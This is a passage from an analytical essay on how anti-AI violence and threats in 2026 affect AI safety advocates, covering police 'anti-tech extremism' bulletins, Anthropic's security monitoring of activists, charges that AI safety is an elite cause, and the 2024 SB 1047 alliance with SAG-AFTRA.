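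This is some evidence that accusers look first at whoever publicly shares the attacker's complaint. After an attack over lost jobs, they would then look first at unions and politicians who campaign on layoffs. But other explanations are less reassuring for AI safety advocates. A city councilor is far less famous than Altman, so the national commentators who like to argue with safety advocates may not have been paying attention. Police also had no suspect, so there was no posting history to search. If they had arrested a man with an old PauseAI account, safety advocates would probably have received much more blame that week.

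Coverage changed after April 10. On April 30 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn ran an Agence France-Presse report, *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026), that put both attacks under one headline and attributed them to existential dread as well as public resentment. The report is careful to say that the attacks have no demonstrable ties to each other. It quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI safety rhetoric, who says that talk of extinction, not worries about employment or the environment, radicalized Moreno-Gama. But the only AI critics in the article who answer for the violence are PauseAI and Stop AI. The residents of Martindale-Brightwood, whose cause was on the note, don't appear.

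The same article quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who wrote that the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" always had the potential to cause violence. Ball was probably thinking of the firebombing, but a reader who has just learned about 13 bullets in a councilman's front door could easily apply the remark to the shooting too.

It can make sense to discuss the two attacks together when studying how people pick up tactics and targets. Mauro Lubrano told AFP that "lone wolves" is an inaccurate name for such attackers because they belong to a shared digital ecosystem, and he connected the recent violence to the vandalism of Tesla cars and dealerships in 2025. But that ecosystem is a bad basis for assigning responsibility. It includes Moreno-Gama, whoever shot at Gibson's house and people who vandalize Teslas, and none of them can answer for the others. The Counter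 Extremism Project also discusses the two April attacks together, but warns that two incidents do not establish a unified movement.

Local opponents of data centers don't seem to have lost much since the shooting. Maggie Lewis, the council's president, called it alarming and unacceptable in April. In July she planned to introduce a moratorium, a temporary ban on building new data centers, even though the city's development commission had rejected the idea earlier that month, according to Hedrick's *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (2026). By early December a citywide moratorium was in force until the end of 2027, according to Focal News' *Indianapolis Opens Data Center Debate to Residents as Moratorium Holds* (2026). Gibson may also have to fight for his seat. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that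 organizers from the Black Church Coalition had warned him and others in April to expect a contest at election time.

The shooting probably caused none of this, since the opposition was strong before it. But Lewis was able to condemn an attacker and still act on a complaint the attacker apparently shared, which is somewhat encouraging for AI safety advocates. Unlike Martindale-Brightwood's residents, who vote in council elections, AI safety advocates are so few and scattered that a legislator who drops them loses hardly any votes.

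### Later attacks, and the missing displaced worker

In September 2026, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at the Montreal building of MILA, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. Vandals also hit a nearby AI company's building. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. One slogan was "burn the data centers". *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) does not report the vandals mentioning jobs, wages or extinction, yet it opens with "anxiety over an AI doomsday reaching a fever pitch". It later offers a better explanation, the backlash against data centers and against officials who ignore that backlash.

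Wilkins does not accuse any AI safety group, but the opening line is the kind of mistake that advocates have reason to worry about, because it treats fear of extinction as the default motive for breaking an AI lab's windows. That motive is an odd one to assume here, since the lab attacked, MILA, was founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could cause human extinction.

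Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* describes the arrest of a 22-year-old in Imperial County, California, who allegedly threatened a local data center developer in a Facebook group. The county's statement did not specify the threats, so his motive is unclear. The account contains no accusation against AI safety advocates.

The Soufan Center, Counter Extremism Project and AFP accounts of anti-AI violence include no attack by a displaced worker, and neither does the news from Montreal and El Centro. The closest case is still the Kimberly-Clark warehouse fire, whose alleged arsonist complained about pay but did not mention AI. Terrorism databases may have missed other cases, but on present evidence, predictions about what would follow a labor-driven attack have to rest on attacks with other motives.

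### How the "anti-technology extremism" label works

Blame can spread through police surveillance as well as public accusation. Police can watch a lawful group without accusing it of anything, and the group may never find out.

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence. Many of the documents warn about anti-technology extremism. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, WIRED found that the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism" appears in none of the FBI's or Homeland Security's public reports on domestic extremism, which suggests that the category is fairly new.

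Unlike many terrorism categories, which are named after a cause such as white supremacy, this one is named after what people oppose, so it can include people who have nothing else in common. A New York counterterrorism bureau highlighted the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of the Zizians, whose extreme views about AI came up in the discussion of the Altman attack, while several fusion centers tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centers. Riethmüller's *Internal documents* adds that the files mention demonstrations against Tesla, and that one report flagged a non-profit's informational video about the harms of data centers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*, a fusion center in Western Pennsylvania listed foreign states and criminal gangs among those who might attack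 data centers.

A bulletin from Philadelphia gives a closer look at the reasoning. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the city's police department, wrote it in December 2025, four months before the April attacks. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) published it the following June. The bulletin says that domestic violent extremists are "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, and then lists signs that the threat is growing in the short term:

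- "more disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US Constitution protects
- small acts of vandalism
- online calls to boycott data centers or protest against them
- extensive criticism of higher electricity bills.

Of these warning signs, only vandalism is a crime. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose having a data center nearby, and many of them presumably complain about their bills. A warning sign that fits so many people is almost useless for finding the few who are dangerous.

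Some of the online posts in the bulletin were nastier and discussed burning down data centers or visiting them with explosives. One anarchist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI". Moreno-Gama adapted the same phrase, which comes from the *Dune* novels, for his username. *Dune* has sold many millions of copies and people who dislike AI often quote it, but a hurried analyst could mistake the coincidence for a connection.

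Suppose a laid-off worker burns down a data center. An analyst files the fire under anti-technology extremism, and the next bulletin cites it as proof that the threat is real. The same bulletin lists protests against AI as a warning sign. When PauseAI marches past OpenAI's office, an officer who has read the bulletin writes a report on the march, although none of the marchers have met the arsonist or share the arsonist's goals. This can happen even if no one involved believes that PauseAI inspired the fire, because the label already links protests to violence.

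Parts of this sequence are on record. The Philadelphia bulletin lists protest as a warning sign, and agencies share news of distant attacks. Maryland's fusion center, the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, passed on *‘No Data Centers’* (2026), a news story about the Indianapolis shooting. But the accounts of the leaked files by Gizmodo, Tom's Hardware and Riethmüller do not name PauseAI, Stop AI or any similar organization. It is therefore reasonable to infer that other people's violence draws police attention to AI safety groups, but these accounts do not confirm it.

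Environmental campaigners have faced similar treatment. The Intercept (2020) reviewed more than a dozen fusion center documents on "environmental extremists" and found wild speculation, inflated threats and close cooperation with private companies. Governor Ed Rendell of Pennsylvania apologized in 2010 after the state's homeland security office paid a contractor for alarming reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that the new files belong to a long tradition of treating protest, or merely strong opinions, as a precursor to violence.

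The Trump administration has given agencies further reasons to use the label. A presidential memorandum on political violence tells them to focus on groups whose views it calls "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". Klippenstein, in *Leak*, quotes State Department talking points for a July 2026 summit that describe a "convergence" between violent far-left networks and "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements". The talking points also announce visa restrictions for members of far-left terrorist "and other aligned groups" who have, among other things, taken part in economic sabotage. Klippenstein thinks the wording could cover a boycott. That is a stretch, though it would certainly cover property damage such as breaking a window. Most AI safety advocates are not on the far left and don't damage property. But "aligned" is vague, and a foreign campaigner who has shared a platform with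 a militant group might reasonably worry about how a visa officer will read it.

### Reports for sale

Private companies sell similar warnings, and they have a commercial reason to make the threat sound large. The journalist Daniel Boguslaw, writing in *The American Prospect*, describes three of them:

- RANE Network offered the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate sales of electricity and gas, a tailored assessment of hostility to the technology sector in March 2025.
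- Kroll, a large corporate investigations firm, markets "risk intelligence" to data center operators, on subjects that include activism and labor tensions.
- Liferaft, which belongs to the security company Securitas, published a report in July 2026 based on thousands of posts about AI executives and data centers.

RANE's May 2026 webinar is the most relevant to labor. Its analysts listed protests by unions, employees who had been laid off or feared it, artists worried about copyright, and environmentalists. They also warned that some anti-tech and environmental groups had a history of turning to violent extremism. As Boguslaw describes it, the webinar covered lawful union pickets and terrorism in the same threat briefing. AI safety advocates who joined a union's campaign could therefore attract such a firm's attention both for taking part in a labor protest and for being seen as anti-tech,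 even if neither they nor the union had broken a law.

Boguslaw goes further and applies the firms' criteria to AI safety advocates. In July hundreds of people marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to protest against existential risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky among them. Boguslaw says that this lawful march fits all three firms' criteria for surveillance. That may well be right, but it is Boguslaw's own reading of the criteria, and the article does not show that any of the firms watched the march. Nor does it say whether the energy commission bought RANE's report. (Anthropic does some monitoring of its own.)

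Boguslaw also calls Yudkowsky the "spiritual leader of the AI-skeptic movement", in an article mostly about opposition to data centers. Yudkowsky argues that AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone, which is nearly the opposite of doubting what it can do. Boguslaw objects to the surveillance but still puts everyone in the same movement, so safety advocates can't count on their sympathizers to distinguish them from other opponents of AI.

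### The case for watching early signs

The agencies have a serious argument. Somebody shot at a house with a child in it, and five months earlier The Soufan Center had warned that online talk of sabotage might grow into a new form of violent extremism. In remarks published by the Miami Herald, Clara Broekaert, an analyst there, dates the spike in threatening talk to early 2024. The Soufan Center found in May that some of the most threatening language concerned local decisions about new data centers, and the officials who make them rarely have bodyguards. If police ignored such posts and a councilor died, the public would rightly want to know why.

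GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), by Jordyn Abrams, cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This is a reason to pay attention to how anti-technology ideas spread, but it does not show that the fear causes the support, since people who distrust institutions in general might score high on both. Also, far more people say in surveys that violence can be justified than ever commit it.

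Sergeant Eric Gripp, a spokesman for Philadelphia's police, also said that their assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not characterize protected speech as criminal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) reports that the bulletin's analysts had only "medium confidence" in the threat and admitted to "a lack of specific information on plans to target" any local site. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, said that police have called lawful dissent suspicious for decades. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, attacked the bulletin even more angrily, so objections to the label do not come only from the left.

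Lubrano and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, the two scholars who have done most to define anti-technology extremism, don't want the term applied this broadly. At a Washington event covered by The National, both cautioned against equating it with organized opposition to data centers or calls for regulation. Lubrano said that listening to people's concerns could reduce extremism. Veilleux-Lepage defended New York State's recent moratorium, arguing that a pause for environmental studies makes it clearer who is responsible for decisions. He thought the technology industry was reacting to it wrongly.

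Their worry is partly practical. According to the Counter Extremism Project's summary of a study on AI and political violence, Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating lawful opposition as a security problem can convince people that peaceful protest no longer works, and so push some of them toward violence. The Lowy Institute cites the Luddites as a labor precedent. These English textile workers of the 1810s first asked for negotiation, regulation and protection, and some began smashing machines only after those requests had repeatedly failed. A single example from two centuries ago is limited evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Police in Oklahoma arrested a farmer after he spoke for a few seconds too long at a public meeting about a data center (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and an arrest like that could weaken his trust in such meetings.

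The Counter Extremism Project proposes a narrower test, under which analysts should look for a specific target, reconnaissance, the capability to attack and movement toward action, and should not treat opposition to AI as a sign of danger in itself. Under that test, Moreno-Gama's talk of "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" and his announcement that it was time to act would at least have justified a closer look. A PauseAI march or a union picket would not, even if an unconnected person with a grievance about AI had carried out an attack the week before.

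## Threats against Anthropic, and whether AI safety advocates would be attacked as part of an elite

People who blame AI safety advocates for attacks on the industry see them as allies of the attackers. Angry workers could make the opposite mistake and see advocates as part of the industry. Anthropic offers a rough test, because it is a rich AI company and also the one best known for its concern about AI's dangers. That reputation doesn't seem to have done much to keep angry people away, which gives advocates less reason to hope that their own concern will protect them.

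### The threats on record

On April 15, 2026, five days after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's San Francisco lobby behind an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a security guard an envelope marked with the name of a top executive and said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article that drew on records of the incident, reports that the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The man may have been threatening the executive, or may have believed that someone else was about to commit a murder.

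That same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a fake name allegedly posted a threat to skin its employees' children as "punishment" for an alleged theft. Ellis and colleagues also saw records showing that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against Anthropic and OpenAI employees.

Some people made threats in their chats with Claude. One user told the chatbot that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic told police that he was going to kill everyone at the company, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. Police did not arrest him, and he later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. In early December, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* described a man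 in South Korea who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat. The company gave his messages and data to the FBI, and the police who visited him found no dangerous materials.

The motives are mostly unclear. As far as anyone has reported, none of these people had lost a job to AI or chosen Anthropic because of its views on safety. The job applicant's complaint about theft may have been purely personal.

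### Whether a reputation for safety helped

Anthropic had some goodwill, even from organized labor. In early 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft then wrote a letter urging those companies to refuse as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. A laid-off worker who had read that letter might have thought better of Anthropic than of its rivals.

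But people who sign letters about military contracts follow the differences between AI companies more closely than most people do. Jasmine Sun wrote on jasmi.news in April that many people group Anthropic and OpenAI together as "Big Tech". Sun added that opponents of AI also see Amodei as somewhat two-faced, for "hand-wringing about workers while profiting from their replacements". Someone who has just lost a job to Claude could resent Anthropic more for expressing concern about unemployment than if it had said nothing.

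The reputation did attract some attention from AI safety advocates, who expect Anthropic to act on its own warnings. In March they chose its office for a protest against the AI race. The protest was lawful, and the protesters wanted the company to be more careful, so it is little evidence of who sends death threats.

Counting threats wouldn't show whether Anthropic's position on safety affects how often it is threatened. The Journal calls Anthropic the most valuable AI startup in the world, which would make it a target whatever it said about safety. Anthropic also monitors conversations with Claude, so it learns of threats that a bank or a carmaker would never hear about. OpenAI's chief executive suffered the only serious attack, but he is the most famous person in the industry. A fair comparison would have to adjust for each company's size, fame and efforts to detect threats, and nobody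 seems to have published one.

Anthropic's reputation for worrying about the dangers of AI probably wouldn't matter much. It has told the public about its fears for years, and many people still can't tell it apart from OpenAI, so a worker who hates AI companies is unlikely to make an exception for Anthropic.

### What Anthropic monitors

*Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026), an investigation published in The American Prospect on September 9, 2026, takes much of its evidence from Anthropic's own staff. In a 2025 podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages the company's security operations center, described an executive's visit to a large city where activists had planned a protest. The organizers moved the protest earlier, and Samdesk, a company that Anthropic pays to detect risks, gave about an hour's warning. Ellison's team then sent the executive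 by another route and in through a hotel's service entrance.

Boguslaw also found an August job advertisement for an intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to track and investigate global threats, including terrorism, crime and "activism". Anthropic had already told The Wall Street Journal that it follows "persons of interest" over time to catch signs of escalation, and several people in the incidents it reported to police were already on its list. On the podcast, another security manager spoke of moving from reacting to events toward predicting and preventing them. Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not reply to the magazine's request for comment.

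One could reply that this is ordinary corporate security, and that a company whose staff receive death threats would be negligent without it. Other companies are doing much the same. Fortune (2025) cites an Allied Universal survey of 620 chief security officers, in which 66 percent of technology firms reported more threats of violence against executives, compared with 46 percent of American firms in general. Allied Universal sells security guards, so it has an interest in the result. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* reports that SpaceX paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in 2025, twice as much as in 2023, and that major AI firms are hiring counterterrorism experts.

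AI companies also have a terrible example of what can happen when they don't report a possible threat. OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a worrying ChatGPT user, but company leaders decided that the danger was not "credible and imminent" and only banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school (Mother Jones, 2026).

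This reply covers most of what Boguslaw found. Organizers announce a protest because they want people to know about it, and a company that learns the new starting time has not spied on anyone. Anthropic also reports threats against others. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) says that in October the company's reviewers flagged a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned a new gun. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that she now faces a second-degree felony charge. People may object to this reporting policy, but Anthropic did not design it to silence its critics.

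The job advertisement is harder to defend because it listed activism alongside terrorism without specifying violent or unlawful activism. The Philadelphia police bulletin similarly included protest among its warning signs. But Boguslaw does not report that Anthropic infiltrated a group or gave police the name of someone who had merely protested.

The case of the man with the rifle is less clear. Boguslaw objects that Anthropic reported him and then refused to show police his messages, citing company policy. The police had to act on the company's summary of a conversation they couldn't read. But people who care about privacy would have objected if Anthropic had handed over the messages, as it did in the South Korean case. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for the company, because it could face significant liability if it stayed silent and somebody died.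 Goldman told the Standard, which Common Dreams quotes, that as AI companies "become more hated" they will feel pressure to report people who shouldn't be targets. A wave of attacks by displaced workers would increase that pressure, and police would then visit many more laid-off people over something they had typed to a chatbot in anger.

### Why the monitoring could hurt advocates

AI safety advocates march to Anthropic's offices, so any system that watches for protests there will watch them too. Some news of the monitoring probably wins them sympathy, because they are also critics of the company. But a person who follows AI only loosely may hear that the AI company famous for safety keeps track of activists, and not know that PauseAI and Anthropic disagree. That person would naturally conclude that "AI safety" people want to protect themselves from the public.

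Boguslaw's own article shows how easily this happens. It counts Americans for Responsible Innovation among "AI's boosters" because the group wants the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity, although the group lobbies for stricter rules on AI. People worried about catastrophe have good reasons to want powerful models heavily guarded, since a thief or saboteur could do a lot of damage with one. Boguslaw worries that the designation would give AI companies more intelligence from federal agencies and more influence over whom those agencies regard as a threat, and that opponents of data centers could then be labeled extremists. Both concerns are reasonable, but an advocate who acts on the concern about theft and sabotage will look to many activists like a friend of the companies.

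The pay gap between the intelligence specialist and the campus security guards makes matters worse. Around the beginning of September, the guards who patrol the OpenAI and Anthropic campuses authorized a strike over stalled pay talks. Anthropic advised its employees to work from home. David Huerta, the president of the guards' union, asked a rally who could survive on $22 an hour in San Francisco. That is about $46,000 a year for full-time work, roughly a quarter of the lowest salary advertised for the intelligence specialist.

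Advertising for somebody to track activism also exposed Anthropic to a charge of hypocrisy. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes how the company disrupted misuse of Claude, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Hunting dissidents is very different from checking whether a protest will block the hotel entrance, but people will listen to that explanation only if they trust the company. Amodei wrote in August that AI has a bad image mainly because of "a crisis of trust", in which ordinary people suspect the industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

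### The charge that AI safety is an elite cause

Suspicion of Anthropic spreads to advocates more easily because many people already see AI safety as a cause for well-connected insiders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* accepts much of this view, though it is sympathetic to the movement. Many of the field's leading figures still speak at effective altruism (EA) conferences and share EA's donors. A former Biden administration official told Politico that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil".

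People also move back and forth between the field's organizations and the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety work, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves make sense if you want the people who build AI to understand its dangers, but from outside they look like a career ladder. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, compared the situation to one in which people terribly worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, and said you might think something was going wrong.

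The charge also comes from within the field. Filan was answering a survey of 17 AI safety experts two years earlier, in which insularity was one of the most common complaints about the field. In the same survey, Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders can't easily trust the field's stated motives when those motives tend to lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking.

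The "Stop the AI Race" protest of March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office on a Saturday. Transformer describes them as mostly men, very earnest and nearly all white. Some AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd around a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, but the signs at the real protest were more esoteric. One expressed the hope that the companies' GPUs, the chips that run AI models, would "chip and shatter". The protesters demanded that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else did. Little at the protest addressed the concerns of workers such as call-center staff.

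AI safety advocates' old habit of dismissing job loss as a short-term harm is harder to excuse given who bears that harm. Transformer cites a UN report that found occupations dominated by women are almost twice as likely to have high automation potential as those dominated by men. Women are also scarce in AI safety, especially in technical jobs, which may be part of why the field gave job loss so little attention.

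Left-wing critics frame the charge in terms of power. *End Times Fascism*, by Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, criticizes tech oligarchs and politicians who profit from visions of the apocalypse. Merchant (2026), in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*, introduces an interview with them by asking why AI companies are still building their products if they believe those products might kill everyone. The same newsletter also recommends Boguslaw's report on the monitoring of activists, calling it "chilling". In *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026), the sociologist Alex Hanna, co-author of *The AI Con*, focuses on the workplace and says that "AI is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class". The interview presents hype about AI as a distraction from its real harms.

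These arguments are mainly about companies and the people who run them, but they extend easily to advocates. If stories about all-powerful AI are advertising, then a non-profit that warns the public about such AI is advertising for the industry for free.

The industry's version is nearly the reverse. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI's risks "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money". In this view, rich donors have set up a network of apparently independent groups to stifle a useful technology. Andreessen thinks that fear of extinction is used to attack AI companies, while many on the left think that it helps those companies sell their products. These views seem incompatible, but both describe a small group with wealthy backers and hidden motives, and a laid-off worker could easily accept that description from either side.

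### What advocates can say in reply

The simplest reply is that advocates want things that would cost AI companies a great deal of money. PauseAI is asking for a halt to the work on which those companies' whole value depends, and a front group would be unlikely to ask for that. PauseAI also asks the companies Merchant's question about why they keep building. The advocates do have donors, but so does the other side. Leading the Future, a group of pro-AI political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million.

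Advocates can correctly add that their social background doesn't determine whether AI is dangerous, but this doesn't answer the complaint about priorities. Well-paid programmers could be right about the risk of extinction and still fail to notice how AI was affecting translators.

The movement is also changing. In February Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices. Akshyae Singh runs a fellowship that trains people to explain AI risk on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argues that lost jobs and surveillance stem from a problem that advocates also worry about, an "unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives". The July march in San Francisco drew hundreds of people, many more than the lower estimates for the one in March.

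Recruiting outsiders can also cause problems. John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article, is the kind of person the movement lacks. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, hired Sherman to lead public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". He said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want AI shut down. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries instead that a clumsy popular movement would squander advocates' credibility as experts. If Leicht is right, some of what critics call elitism is also why legislators listen to advocates.

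The critics are largely wrong about whose interests AI safety advocates serve, but they are largely right about who the advocates have been, and an attacker may care only about that.

### How attackers choose targets

To attack a person, someone has to have heard of them, hold them responsible and be able to reach them. If one of these conditions is barely met, the other two hardly matter. For example, a worker who has never heard of a think tank won't attack it, even if its office is easy to enter.

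Extremists can blame people who are only loosely connected to what they oppose. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, planted or mailed 16 bombs over 17 years and killed three people. He chose targets such as computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives because they represented a technological order he hated, whatever they had personally done. From the 1980s to the 2000s, animal rights extremists sent letter bombs to individual researchers and drove some of them out of the field. British campaigners also targeted companies that only supplied the laboratories. People like these would probably not have spared a researcher at an AI company for working on its safety team.

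Protection affects which of the hated people gets attacked. If a company gives its chief executive bodyguards, an attacker set on hurting him has to give up or take a greater risk, but one who would attack anybody in the industry can choose an unguarded engineer instead. Veilleux-Lepage expects this shift to softer targets. The logic is sound, but attacks related to AI provide little evidence for or against it. The best-known attack on a soft target was the shooting at Ron Gibson's house in Indianapolis, and Gibson was not targeted in place of someone better protected. He had backed the data center himself, and the shooting happened four days before the attack on Altman.

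For displaced workers, the employer who replaced them is a more obvious target than any of these people. Chamel Abdulkarim allegedly set fire to the warehouse where he worked, which was easy for him to reach, and complained about the pay there. A worker with a similar grievance about AI might well blame a manager first, then the company that sold the software, and AI safety advocates only later, if at all.

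| Possible target | Would a displaced worker have heard of it? | Would the worker blame it for lost jobs? | How well protected is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety non-profit | Probably not, apart from a few famous authors | Only if it seemed to be part of the industry | Poorly |
| Protest group | Possibly, since it seeks publicity | Hardly, since it wants AI development to stop | Very poorly, because anyone can join a march |
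| Safety researcher at an AI company | Usually not, but more likely since September 2026 | Quite possibly, as an employee of the company | Well at the office, much less well at home |

Most workers don't know that AI safety non-profits exist, which is the non-profits' best defense. Workers who do know of them might hold them responsible along with AI companies, because their links to the companies are easy to find. Someone who looked up a non-profit's donors and its staff's former employers could decide within an hour that it was the industry's charity wing. The non-profits' conferences may be more exposed than their offices, since they bring advocates and company employees together on an announced date. An attacker targeting the employees might not try to tell them apart from the advocates, and would have no way to do so.

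Protest groups are the easiest of the three for an attacker to reach, but they are also the hardest to blame for AI, since they publicly demand an end to its development. They face more danger from a hostile supporter of AI, or from a militant who thinks peaceful marchers are cowards, than from someone angry about losing a job.

Safety researchers inside companies are in the worst position, and it recently got worse. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" within this decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Few people outside the field had heard of Coxon or Hubinger before, but within five days Coxon's post had more than 26 million views.

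Some readers will admire the honesty of such a confession. Others will conclude that these people knew how dangerous their work was and took the salary anyway, which is easy to believe for someone who has lost a job to AI. Coxon's resignation weakens that accusation against Coxon, but it also ends the protection of the company's guards. Hubinger still works for the company, and so is more open to the accusation but still has the guards, at least during office hours.

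### Recorded threats against safety groups

No displaced worker is known to have threatened or attacked an AI safety non-profit or protest group. The Wall Street Journal describes threats against employees of AI companies. Safety non-profits don't appear as targets in its coverage, in The Soufan Center's monitoring, or in the other accounts of anti-AI violence in 2025 and 2026.

The closest case is the September vandalism at MILA, a large AI research center in Montreal. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, has warned that AI could cause extinction, but the vandals may not have known that. The attack is some evidence that a connection with AI safety doesn't protect a laboratory, but almost no evidence that anyone would target a group because it works on safety.

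The lack of recorded threats is only mildly reassuring. The Journal found its cases through police records about two of the most closely watched companies in the world, and nobody seems to have done a similar search for small non-profits. These groups may also keep threats to themselves, since publicity can encourage more threats. But a serious attack would probably have made the news, since reporters covered even a broken window in Montreal that year.

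Advocates may have been too obscure to attack. If so, they will be in more danger as they reach the public, unless the workers who hear of them also learn that advocates want the companies to stop.

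## California's SB 1047: an early alliance with a union, and the argument over repeating it

Workers are more likely to learn about AI safety advocates' goals from their union than from a think tank. Advocates in California got an early chance to work with a union in 2024, when SAG-AFTRA, which represents screen actors and other performers, backed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. The episode shows what each side wanted from the other, and how easily a governor could satisfy one and disappoint the other. It can't show how violence affects allies, because nobody in that coalition is known to have turned to violence.

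### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. The bill applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, and to expensive modified versions of them.

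Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm". The text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, defines this as harm that a model causes or makes possible, of these kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
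- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other comparably grave harms to public safety.

Before training a model, developers would have had to protect it from theft, make sure they could shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether they were following it. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have inspected them every year. The state attorney general could also have held them liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

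The bill's definition of critical harm did not cover job losses, even if a model put every voice actor in Los Angeles out of work. It also did not cover stolen voices or pornographic fakes of actresses.

### Why the actors backed it, and what they got

SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and won a rule requiring studios to get performers' informed consent and pay them before making digital replicas of them. In September 2024 the union wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of SB 1047. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the union as saying it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses". The union cited fake pornography of its members and the theft of their likenesses, alongside the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

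AI companies' products can help people make both fake pornography and biological weapons, though the two have little else in common. The Verge concluded that groups like SAG-AFTRA saw strategic value in joining the coalition even though the bill didn't address their main concerns. Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, which also backed the bill, saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold big technology companies accountable. The union may well have thought the same way. If California could regulate AI companies to prevent catastrophes, it would be harder to argue that the state couldn't regulate them to protect actors.

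Neither side had to do much for the alliance. The union sent a letter and asked its 160,000 members for their support on X. Later that month more than 125 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda and J.J. Abrams, signed an open letter for the bill. The Verge Today's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* describes these endorsements as the first organized celebrity effort for AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's own interests. As far as the record shows, the advocates gave the union very little. They did not add protections for performers to SB 1047, and the union pursued those in separate bills.

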